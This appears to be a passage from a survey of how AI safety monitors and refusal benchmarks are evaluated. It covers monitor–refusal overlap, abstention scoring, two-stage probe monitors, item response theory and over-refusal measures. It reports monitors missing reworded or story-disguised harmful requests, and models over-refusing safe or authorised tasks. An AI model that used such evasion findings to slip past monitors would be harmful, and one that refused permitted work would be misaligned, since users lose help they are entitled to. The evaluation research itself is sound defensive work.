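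A likely reason is that the model and its monitor respond to the same warning signs. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote each of 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from real users. On the indirect versions, every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. The gap was smallest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones, and largest for Meta's Llama Guard 3, which caught 26% and 4%.

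Running two monitors together helped little once Karne accounted for the extra false alarms. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered softer versions of them. With false alarms at 1%, the best single monitor let through 153 of these. The best pair let through 108, but its false alarms rose to 1.8%, and at that rate the best single monitor let through 116. Karne got a larger improvement by retraining one monitor on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness. Its catch rate rose from 24% to 89% on requests that Gemma answered, but it also flagged 9% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, up from 0.4%.

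In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used the model's own refusals as the baseline for judging monitors. They tested 15 models on requests reworded to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look alarming. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers then set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused.

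Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads a model's activations, caught 23% of harmful requests when it read the activations at the end of the user's request. It caught 44% when it read them just before the model's reply, compared with the model's 32%. Mishra and colleagues then compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. Each model's score tended to follow that model's own decision, which would not happen if the score depended only on the request. The monitor's second reading was therefore largely detecting that the model was about to refuse.

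The second reading caught about 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and 18% of those it answered. Used alongside the model's refusals, it would stop about another 12% of all harmful requests. This probably overstates the benefit. The researchers identified refusals by looking for set phrases, and when they audited 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Each model's threshold also depended on only about 24 harmless requests, so small changes in the test set could change the results.

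Llama Guard 3, which is trained separately from the models it protects, caught 40% at the same false-alarm rates. A separate monitor can therefore help, but Karne's results for the same classifier show that it can miss the same harmful requests as the model. Catching a request that the model would refuse may still be useful, because the sender might try again with different wording. But an evaluation that doesn't separate refused from answered requests can't show how much harm a monitor prevents.

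### The case for AUROC

McDermott and colleagues defend AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows where they will be used. At that stage nobody has chosen a threshold or decided how bad a missed harmful case is relative to a false alarm, so there is no reason to care more about one ranking mistake than another. AUROC weights these mistakes equally. If a harmful case scores just below a harmless one, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking.

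The main alternative to AUROC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to mistakes among high scores. *Reasoning's Razor* says that researchers recommend precision-recall analysis when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. McDermott and colleagues argue that the rarity of positive cases alone is a bad reason to prefer this measure, and that the measure can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. But they agree that high scores should count more when false alarms are a serious problem. Their defence of AUROC therefore doesn't apply when an operator already knows that reviewers can check only 1,000 alarms.

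AUROC is also less noisy. With 38 harmful cases and 75 harmless ones, it uses all 2,850 possible pairs, while a 5% threshold set on those 75 cases would depend on the three or four highest scores. In an extreme example from Tehabsim and colleagues, one monitor on Llama 2 caught 11% of a family of attacks when it raised 27 false alarms on 500 harmless prompts, and 100% when it raised 38. On Mistral, changing only the example prompts that the monitor used for comparison moved its catch rate for the same family between 0 and 100%, while its average AUROC stayed fairly stable.

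A single catch rate at a single review budget can be as misleading as AUROC. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) measure both how well detectors rank prompts and how they perform at fixed low false positive rates. They find that the best detector varies by test set. Tehabsim and colleagues keep AUROC as a secondary measure, for ranking.

Gao trained a monitor for low false positive rates. In the refusal task, this lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the catch rate at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. An evaluator who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that budget. But Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% budget lowered the catch rate at that budget from 72% to 57%.

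## How should a system be scored when it may abstain?

The monitors so far could only allow or block a request. A monitor can also abstain and refer the request to a person or a more capable model. Referral prevents some errors but creates work for whoever receives the request, so a fair score has to count that work against the monitor.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for abstaining comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, under this rule, a system should abstain when the expected loss from its best available action is higher than the loss from abstaining.

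Take the earlier monitor with a cost ratio c of 0.1, for which allowing a request costs 0.9p on average and blocking it costs 0.1(1 − p). Suppose a referral costs 0.03 and the reviewer is always right. The monitor should then refer a request when both of these hold:

0.9p > 0.03 and 0.1(1 − p) > 0.03

That means referring every request with p between about 0.03 and 0.70. This range extends only 0.07 below the usual threshold of 0.1 but 0.60 above it, because the expected cost of allowing a request rises nine times as fast with p as the expected cost of blocking it falls. An operator who referred only requests within 0.07 of the threshold would block a request with p = 0.3. Blocking it has an expected cost of 0.07, more than twice the cost of a review.

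The abstention band is symmetrical only when both errors are equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) covers that case. If either error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.2, the system should abstain between 0.2 and 0.8. The band can also vanish. With c = 0.1, learning the truth is never worth more than 0.09, so the operator should refer nothing if the loss from a review is greater than that.

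*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Operators may not know the cost of a referral either. Franc and colleagues consider setting a maximum error rate and answering as many cases as possible, or setting a minimum share of cases to answer and minimizing the error rate. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to rank cases by the expected cost of the best action and abstain on those above a cut-off. An operator whose reviewers can handle 200 requests a day can therefore refer the 200 with the highest expected cost.

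### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that a system answers itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A system that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. With a stricter threshold for answering, it might answer 50 and get 1 wrong, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 2%. Plotting these pairs for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

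Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen at random, so it gives 5% coverage as much weight as 95% coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that the area also gives too much weight to confident errors. At low coverage the system has answered few cases, so a single error produces a high error rate.

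Suppose two systems each rank 100 cases by confidence, from highest to lowest. System E makes one error, on the case it ranks first. System F makes seven, on the cases it ranks 50th to 56th.

| | Errors | Area under the risk–coverage curve | Area with all cases in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System E | 1 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| System F | 7 | 0.046 | 0.034 |

F scores better than E on the usual area, although F makes seven times as many errors. The last column uses Traub and colleagues' alternative, which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all cases instead of only the answered ones. E scores better on this measure, and it is the better choice for any operator who wants more than half the cases answered.

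The problem also occurs with real data. On a standard image test, the usual area measure ranked one method above another that was more accurate and better at ranking its own errors. The better method ranked lower because a few of its 446 errors were confident ones, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Switching to the new measure changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

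A safety evaluator might want to penalise confident errors heavily, since nobody reviews them. But the usual metric, the area under the risk-coverage curve, penalises errors by confidence rank regardless of harm, so a mislabelled photograph can count as much as a missed weapons request. Weighting each error by its severity would be more direct.

### Comparing systems at the same coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) describes two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first answers only 0.05% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 8% for the second, but it also answers only about 5% correctly, compared with 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be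 99% accurate if it answered only its most confident 5%. A fair test compares their error rates at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

Zhang and colleagues used this test on TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain. At a given coverage, a model can lower its error rate by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. On average, the original model had answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined incorrectly. Withholding the original model's least certain answers, as ranked by a strong measure of uncertainty, worked just as well, since 84.6% of those answers were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. An evaluator who looked only at its lower error rate might have concluded that training had made the model better at recognizing its own limits.

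### Rewards for guessing

A single score for the whole test has to put a price on abstaining. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use

utility = ((1 − τ) × correct − τ × wrong)/N

where τ is the required confidence and N is the number of questions, including unanswered ones, which earn nothing. A model with a probability p of being right expects to score p − τ by answering, so it should answer only when p is above τ.

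Here are two models on 100 questions with τ = 0.9, where one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85% | −0.05 |
| Answers 70 questions | 66 | 4 | 30 | 66% | +0.03 |

The first model has higher accuracy, but the second has higher utility. Their utilities are equal when τ is about 0.63, so below that value the model that answers everything is the better choice.

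Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading teaches models to guess when they are unsure. Accuracy scoring counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. This sets the confidence threshold τ at zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong. They propose including in each question the confidence required to answer and the penalty for an error.

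The same team tested this idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They gave 4,326 factual questions to four models released in 2025, with and without a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The last column shows scores when the prompt explained that abstaining earned half a point, which is equivalent to subtracting one point for each error.

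| | Accuracy, without and with the remedy | Penalised score, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 0.14, 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalised score. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by never answering.

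The paper also reports that the remedy helps when errors carry no penalty and the prompt says so. But in that condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the result doesn't show that abstention can improve accuracy.

Stating the penalty makes the test less realistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because users rarely say how confident a model should be. The test measures whether a model can follow a stated rule, but not whether it can recognise high stakes by itself. A single penalty also gives all errors the same weight. In the paper's example, inventing the meaning of an acronym would do less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so an evaluator would need a higher τ for the second question.

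Terven and colleagues found that a system that abstains well on one set of questions may not do so on another. They trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised coverage on the trivia set TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate on answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%. The researchers calibrated both methods on TriviaQA alone. On a second set, NQ-Open, the selector again did better than the filter but still scored below zero.

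### Consistent but wrong

A common way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how widely they vary. Researchers call this variation semantic entropy. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and two related measures on four small models.

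The main weakness of using semantic entropy to decide when to abstain is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Qwen3 4B had an entropy near zero on many trivia questions, including some it got wrong, so no threshold could separate those wrong answers from the right ones. If a fifth of a model's zero-entropy answers were wrong, its error rate would stay at about 20% even at the strictest threshold. Semantic entropy still had an AUROC of 0.844 for telling Qwen's wrong answers from its right ones, so the problem would not show up in an overall ranking score. This kind of check would also miss the models in *Humanity's First Exam* that failed the same questions on every try, and any repeated error under Kalai and colleagues' remedy.

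With entropy measures alone, Ministral 8B had to abstain on nearly every biomedical question to bring its error rate down to 15%. Adding a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers lowered the error rate it could reach without abstaining that often. The combination generally did better across the four models, although adding the probe to semantic entropy didn't reliably help on the hardest medical questions. Phillips and colleagues tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

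### Guarantees that hold only on average

An operator may want assurance that the error rate on answered questions will stay below a target. Conformal risk control offers this by choosing a threshold on a sample of labelled cases, with a margin for chance. But the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, and it holds only while new cases come from the same mix as the sample.

Suppose that, among the questions a system answers, it gets 5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones wrong. If 10% of the answered questions are hard, its overall error rate is 8.5%, within a target of 10%. If the share of hard questions rises to 30%, the error rate rises to 15.5%. Even in the first case, people who ask hard questions get answers with an error rate four times the 10% target.

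Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single threshold broke a 10% target in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. Their method sets a separate threshold for each group, such as easy, medium and hard questions, and makes each one stricter to allow for the number of groups. On a set of school science questions, with no shift in the mix, Qwen3-4B broke the target in 11% of trials with a single threshold and in none of 500 trials with group thresholds, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%.

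Some of the improvement probably comes from answering less. With group thresholds, the average error rate was 1.8%, far below the 10% target, and the comparison doesn't include a single threshold at 48% coverage. On a harder benchmark, the method made some models abstain entirely. It also can't protect a group that nobody has labelled, such as the patients without chest drains in the X-ray study.

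### Two-stage monitors

Abstention can make monitoring cheaper, because an inexpensive first stage can decide the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to a more expensive classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first stage is an activation probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The probe allows requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, decides the rest.

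The researchers compared systems by a weighted error rate. Because attacks are very rare, a one-percentage-point rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. The probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%. Together they did better than either alone when Flash checked about 8% of requests, and a combination could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving.

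The combination probably helps because the two stages fail on different attacks. Flash missed 13.5% of attacks spread over several messages and the probe missed 26.3%, but Flash missed 8.7% of known jailbreaks and the probe only 2.4%. Kramár and colleagues also found that the best band need not be symmetrical around the probe's threshold, as Chow's rule would predict. Sending Flash more than the best share of requests made results worse.

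*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a similar benefit from sending a probe's least certain cases to a language model. The combination did better than either one alone, even when the language model was weaker than the probe overall. The benefit depends on how well the second stage does on the cases it receives.

The stage that uses less compute is sometimes the more accurate one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments of agents' work, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation traces. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled segments, and running it on an extra processor slowed the main model's output by only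 0.6%. An operator who assumed the larger model was more accurate and let it overrule the probe could lose many correct decisions.

### When reviewers make mistakes

The main objection to scoring abstention this way is that it moves the hardest cases to reviewers, who may also get them wrong. Selective risk excludes those cases, and the utility formula scores them as zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) explicitly sets the penalty for abstaining at zero when checking scientific claims. If abstaining really had no penalty, Chow's rule would refer every case with any doubt. Traub and colleagues describe another measure, for models that work with human moderators, that counts no errors on reviewed cases.

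Penalizing abstention can change which model has the higher utility. In the example with 100 questions, the model that answered 70 comes out ahead only if the penalty for each of its 30 unanswered questions is less than about 0.27, or 2.7 times the credit for a right answer.

Chow's rule can include the reviewer's errors. Let d be the price of a review, u the share of harmful requests that the reviewer misses, and v the share of harmless ones that the reviewer blocks. The expected cost of a referral is then

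d + (1 − c) × p × u + c × (1 − p) × v

With c = 0.1 and d = 0.03 as before, the band shrinks quickly as reviewers get worse:

| Reviewer's error rate on both kinds of request | Refer when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03 and 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.05 and 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.09 and 0.12 |

An evaluator can score the system and its reviewers together by running both on the same cases, counting the errors in the final decisions and adding a penalty for each review. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.3 for a review, the same proportions as above. A monitor that decides 1,000 requests alone misses 10 harmful requests and raises 40 false alarms. If it refers its 100 least certain requests, of which 20 are harmful, it misses 2 harmful requests and raises 10 false alarms on the rest.

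| | Monitor's errors | Reviews | Reviewers' errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | 130 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Reviewers never wrong | 28 | 30 | 0 | 58 |
| Reviewers wrong 10% of the time | 28 | 30 | 26 | 84 |
| Reviewers wrong 30% of the time | 28 | 30 | 78 | 136 |

Selective risk is 1.3% in all three rows with referrals, but in the last one the operator would have done better without reviewers. On the referred requests, the monitor would have missed 8 of the 20 harmful ones and blocked 30 of the 80 harmless ones. The reviewers in the last row are still more accurate than that, but their better decisions save only 24, while their time costs 30.

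The evaluator has to measure the reviewers' error rate on referred cases, because the rate on ordinary cases would probably be too low, just as medical tests look better on clear-cut patients. The measurement also has to take place under normal working conditions, because reviewers who see the monitor's score may defer to it, much as the judges in Albright's study responded to an algorithm's recommendation. The evaluator needs a separate source for the right answers, since treating the reviewers' verdicts as correct would make their error rate zero by definition.

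The evaluator should also check a random sample of the requests the monitor decided alone. Google's probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, and any that scored below the lower threshold would not have reached the second stage.

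## Which benchmark items should count most, and what if experts disagree about them?

Unlike an operator, who can't control which requests arrive, a benchmark designer chooses every item. An item that every model gets right costs as much to run as any other but doesn't help distinguish the models. Psychologists who design exams have the same problem with questions that are too easy or too hard. They use item response theory to estimate how much each question reveals about the test-taker.

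### Item response theory

The theory gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item two parameters. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In a safety benchmark, a correct answer is a safe response, and a model's ability, θ, is its general tendency to respond safely. If an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.5, a model with an ability of 0 gets it right half the time, and a model with an ability of 2 gets it right about 95% of the time. Researchers estimate difficulty, discrimination and ability from a table of which models got which items right.

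An item's information measures how much one answer narrows down θ. It is the square of the slope of P, divided by the variance of the answer. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

a²P(1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 1.5 provides information of 0.56 when P is 0.5 and 0.11 when P is 0.95. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) notes that information adds up across independent items. The standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total. To get a standard error of 0.3, an evaluator needs about 20 items that the model has an even chance of getting right, or about 104 that it has a 95% chance of getting right.

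A pass-or-fail decision requires precision at the pass mark, so the most useful items are those that a system exactly at that mark would get right about half the time. This resembles the earlier result that knowing the truth about a request is most valuable at the decision threshold, but that result concerned the probability that a request is harmful, not the probability that a model handles it correctly. A cleverly disguised request for a weapon can be informative even though it is clearly harmful.

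### Adaptive tests of language models

An adaptive test uses this formula to choose its questions. In the usual procedure, described in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), the test picks the item with the most information at the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate after the answer, and stops once the standard error is small enough. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applied this method to language models. In its simulation of a model improving during training, the most informative items of one benchmark shifted from very easy to very hard. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports that the method cut the number of items needed on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by a factor of 50.

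Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried the method on six safety benchmarks. They counted how many items an adaptive test needed to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark (a rank correlation of at least 0.90). The last column shows the correlation for the same number of items picked at random.

| Benchmark | Items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
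|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Selecting items carefully cuts AIR-Bench by 99.9%, to six items, but random selection achieves most of that reduction. With 38 random items, a 99.3% reduction, the correlation was already 0.93, because a rough ranking of ten models doesn't take many questions. Six items also can't cover more than six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so an evaluator could rank the models well and learn nothing about how they handle most kinds of harm.

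Random selection did slightly better than adaptive selection on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that adaptive tests help most when items differ widely in discrimination. SafetyBench does not fit this pattern, because its items differ in discrimination nearly as much as those of any benchmark in the study.

They also found that ability estimates can separate models with similar scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. However, counting failures would also have separated the two models in their example, which scored 95.7% and 99.9% on 1,000 items and so had 43 failures and 1.

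An adaptive test can be inaccurate for a new model that is unlike those used to set the scale. Wang, Yu and Zhang set their scale with nine open-weight models, then tested five others on four kinds of task. Seven of the 20 results fell outside the range of the original nine models. For refusing harmful requests, the adaptive estimate differed from an estimate based on all the items by an average of 0.13 inside that range and 0.74 outside it. The researchers address this by creating new items at the right difficulty for such models.

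Item parameters also depend on who took the test. *Position* (2025) warns that parameters fitted to people may not hold for language models, and Spagliardi and colleagues say their parameters describe only the models they tested. An item that separated last year's models may not separate this year's. Challenge sets that developers build from earlier models' failures have the same problem.

Evaluators should also avoid reporting the raw pass rate from an adaptive test. Such a test is designed to select items that the model has an even chance of passing, so a good model and a poor one could both pass about half of theirs. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) cautions that the pass rate on selected questions need not be close to the pass rate on the whole benchmark. Evaluators should instead report the estimated ability, or the full-benchmark score it predicts.

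*Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) adds that information is a poor guide to precision after only a few answers, and that choosing items by information tends to select the same ones repeatedly. Developers could then train on those items, deliberately or by accident, and raise a model's score without making it safer.

### An informative item need not be severe

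The formula a²P(1 − P) does not account for harm. Suppose two benchmark items each have a discrimination of 1.5 and represent equally common requests. One is a request for a rude joke, which a model handles correctly half the time. The other is a request for help with a poison, which the model handles correctly 99% of the time, but an error on it does 100 times as much harm.

| | Information | Expected harm per request |
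|---|---|---|
| Rude joke | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Poison | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The joke is 25 times as informative as the poison request, so weighting items by information would mostly measure how the model handles jokes. But the poison request accounts for twice as much expected harm.

Some shortened benchmarks would leave out the poison request. When Spagliardi and colleagues built fixed subsets for reuse, they discarded items with almost no variation between models, which, with the number of models they had, meant items on which every model did the same thing. If every model so far has refused to help with a nerve agent, that request can't improve the ranking. But if a fault in training made the next model agree to help, the shortened test wouldn't catch it. Spagliardi and colleagues also reduced graded judgements to safe or unsafe, and acknowledge that this discards information about severity.

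An evaluator can avoid this by using how informative an item is only to decide whether to run it, and how severe it is to decide how much an error counts. The evaluator would then choose the most informative items within each level of severity, and always run a fixed set of the most severe ones, even if their answers seem predictable.

### Why both kinds of error must count

Over-refusal benchmarks check that a model hasn't improved its safety score by refusing more of everything. XSTest, for example, includes 250 safe prompts that contain words or topics associated with harm, and OR-Bench generates such prompts automatically on a larger scale.

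Measuring only unsafe responses can be misleading if the model also starts refusing safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

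A model could still do well on separate sets of harmful and harmless requests by learning superficial differences between them, such as topic or vocabulary. Matched pairs make this harder because the two requests are as similar as possible except for a fact that changes whether the model should comply. Suppose an agent is asked to send a hospital's patient records to an outside address. In one version, the agent's files show that the address belongs to an auditor with permission to see the records. In the other, the auditor's permission expired last month.

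López-Ávila and colleagues tested models on 1,539 pairs of political requests, each with one acceptable request and one harmful one. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut refusals of the acceptable requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. The models therefore wrongly refused about 443 fewer acceptable requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the change is an improvement unless failing to refuse a harmful request is more than about seven times as bad as refusing an acceptable one.

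### AgentBoundary

*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that use tools. The researchers started with harmful tasks and had a language model write three variants of each, with the same tools and a similar workflow. Their main test has 4,000 tasks in 1,000 families, each made up of a harmful task and its three variants.

| | Looks routine | Looks risky |
|---|---|---|
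| Authorised | Easy-Benign | Hard-Benign |
| Unauthorised | Covert-Malicious | Harmful-Source |

The agent often can't tell from the instructions alone whether a task is authorised. It has to find out as it works, for example by checking who owns a file or where a message will go.

The main results compare Hard-Benign tasks with Covert-Malicious ones. These aren't strictly matched pairs, because appearance changes along with permission. To isolate the effect of permission, an evaluator would have to compare tasks within one column of the table. But the comparison does catch agents that judge by appearances, since appearances are misleading in both cases. Here are seven of the 17 systems tested:

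| | Hard-Benign tasks completed | Covert-Malicious tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 are equally safe on the covert tasks, but Kimi completes twice as many of the authorised ones. SmolLM3-3B may be safe largely because it is incompetent, since it handled only 2.6% of all the tasks correctly.

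Combining the two columns into one score, the share of families in which a system gets both tasks right, could hide a large difference between systems. Kimi would score between 58.2% and 58.7% and the uncensored Qwen between 56.6% and 66.4%, so they could tie even though Qwen mishandles a third of the covert tasks and Kimi almost none. Which is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on how many tasks are unauthorised. If half are, Kimi is better as long as a miss is about as bad as a false alarm or worse. If only one in 100 is, Kimi is better only when a miss is at least 94 times as bad. The figure of 94 is probably too high for real use, because most authorised tasks don't look risky and Kimi would complete more of them than it does in the benchmark.

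An agent can also fail an authorised task because it lacks the skill. The Easy-Benign tasks are meant to check for this, but the main results don't report them separately. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action. With this model's help, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the Hard-Benign tasks, up from 28.7%, so many of its original failures probably came from excessive caution.

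Its safety on the covert tasks stayed at 99.5% but fell from 99.4% to 95.5% across all 4,000 tasks. Unsafe behaviour on the other three kinds of task must have risen by about 5 percentage points on average, which an evaluator who looked only at the two main measures would have missed.

Language-model judges scored each run from 0 to 3, with 2 as the pass mark. Human ratings were within one point of theirs in 91% of comparisons for helpfulness and 97% for risk. This is weaker support for their scores than it seems, because a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail.

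### Refusals across paraphrases

A paraphrase test changes a prompt's wording but not its meaning, so the model's decision shouldn't change. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, reworded 2,000 supposedly harmless prompts up to five times each and gave the rewordings to nine models. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts.

For each refused prompt, the researchers found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They scored how differently the model had processed the refused and accepted prompts, using its internal representations of the words and its predictions of the next word. They counted a refusal as a severe contradiction if it scored at least 0.75. By this measure, 40.9% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's were severe contradictions.

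The contrast depends a lot on the choice of cut-off. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and each model's scores varied little, so a cut-off of 0.75 catches many of Mistral's refusals and almost none of Qwen's. A score for how differently a model processes two prompts is also hard to relate to anything a user would notice.

A simpler measure would be the share of requests that a model refuses in some wordings but not others. With six wordings of each request, a refusal rate of 4.7% could mean that the model refuses every wording of 4.7% of requests or, if its refusals were random, at least one wording of about 25%. In the random case, many more users would run into a refusal, but most could get an answer by rephrasing.

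A test with only harmless prompts can't reveal unsafe compliance. Testing for that requires rewording harmful requests, as Karne did. Some of the refusals may also have been correct, because Anonto and colleagues kept only rewordings that automatic classifiers had given a middling risk score, between 0.30 and 0.70, and a careful reviewer might consider some of those prompts harmful.

### When the label is wrong

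Items like these are informative because models answer them differently, but people may also disagree about the right answers. Giving these items extra weight then magnifies any errors in their labels.

Suppose a benchmark has 900 clear items, 1% of them mislabelled, and 100 borderline items, 20% of them mislabelled. Model G answers every item correctly. Model H matches the label on every borderline item, even when the label is wrong, perhaps because it saw those labels in training. It matches the label on 95% of the clear items.

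| | Equal weights | Borderline items count nine times |
|---|---|---|
| Model G | 97.1% | 89.5% |
| Model H | 95.5% | 97.5% |

The extra weight puts the worse model ahead. In both columns, G loses points only where the benchmark is wrong.

The information formula can account for label error. If a label is wrong with probability q, regardless of how the model answers, the information in an item with P = 0.5 shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2q)². With a discrimination of 1.5 and a q of 0.2, the information falls from 0.56 to 0.20. If the model gets another item right 80% of the time, and that item has the same discrimination and a reliable label, its information is 0.36, so it would be the better choice.

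Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels using answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones. When they agree less often, the label may be wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once assuming a perfect model would always match the label and once assuming it never would. They flagged the item if the second assumption fitted better.

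This flagged 874 items, or about 5% of those they could fit. One flagged label marked an answer as the better one even though it claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Some errors came from automatic labelling rules or older benchmarks, and other flagged items had no single best answer.

GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Those rates imply that the method finds a little over half of the bad items. GPT-5.4's judgments aren't independent evidence, because it is a strong model and the method already relies on strong models' opinions. If strong models shared a mistake, such as refusing a legitimate medical question, the method could flag a correct label. Land and Bikel therefore treat flagged items as a list for review, not as corrections.

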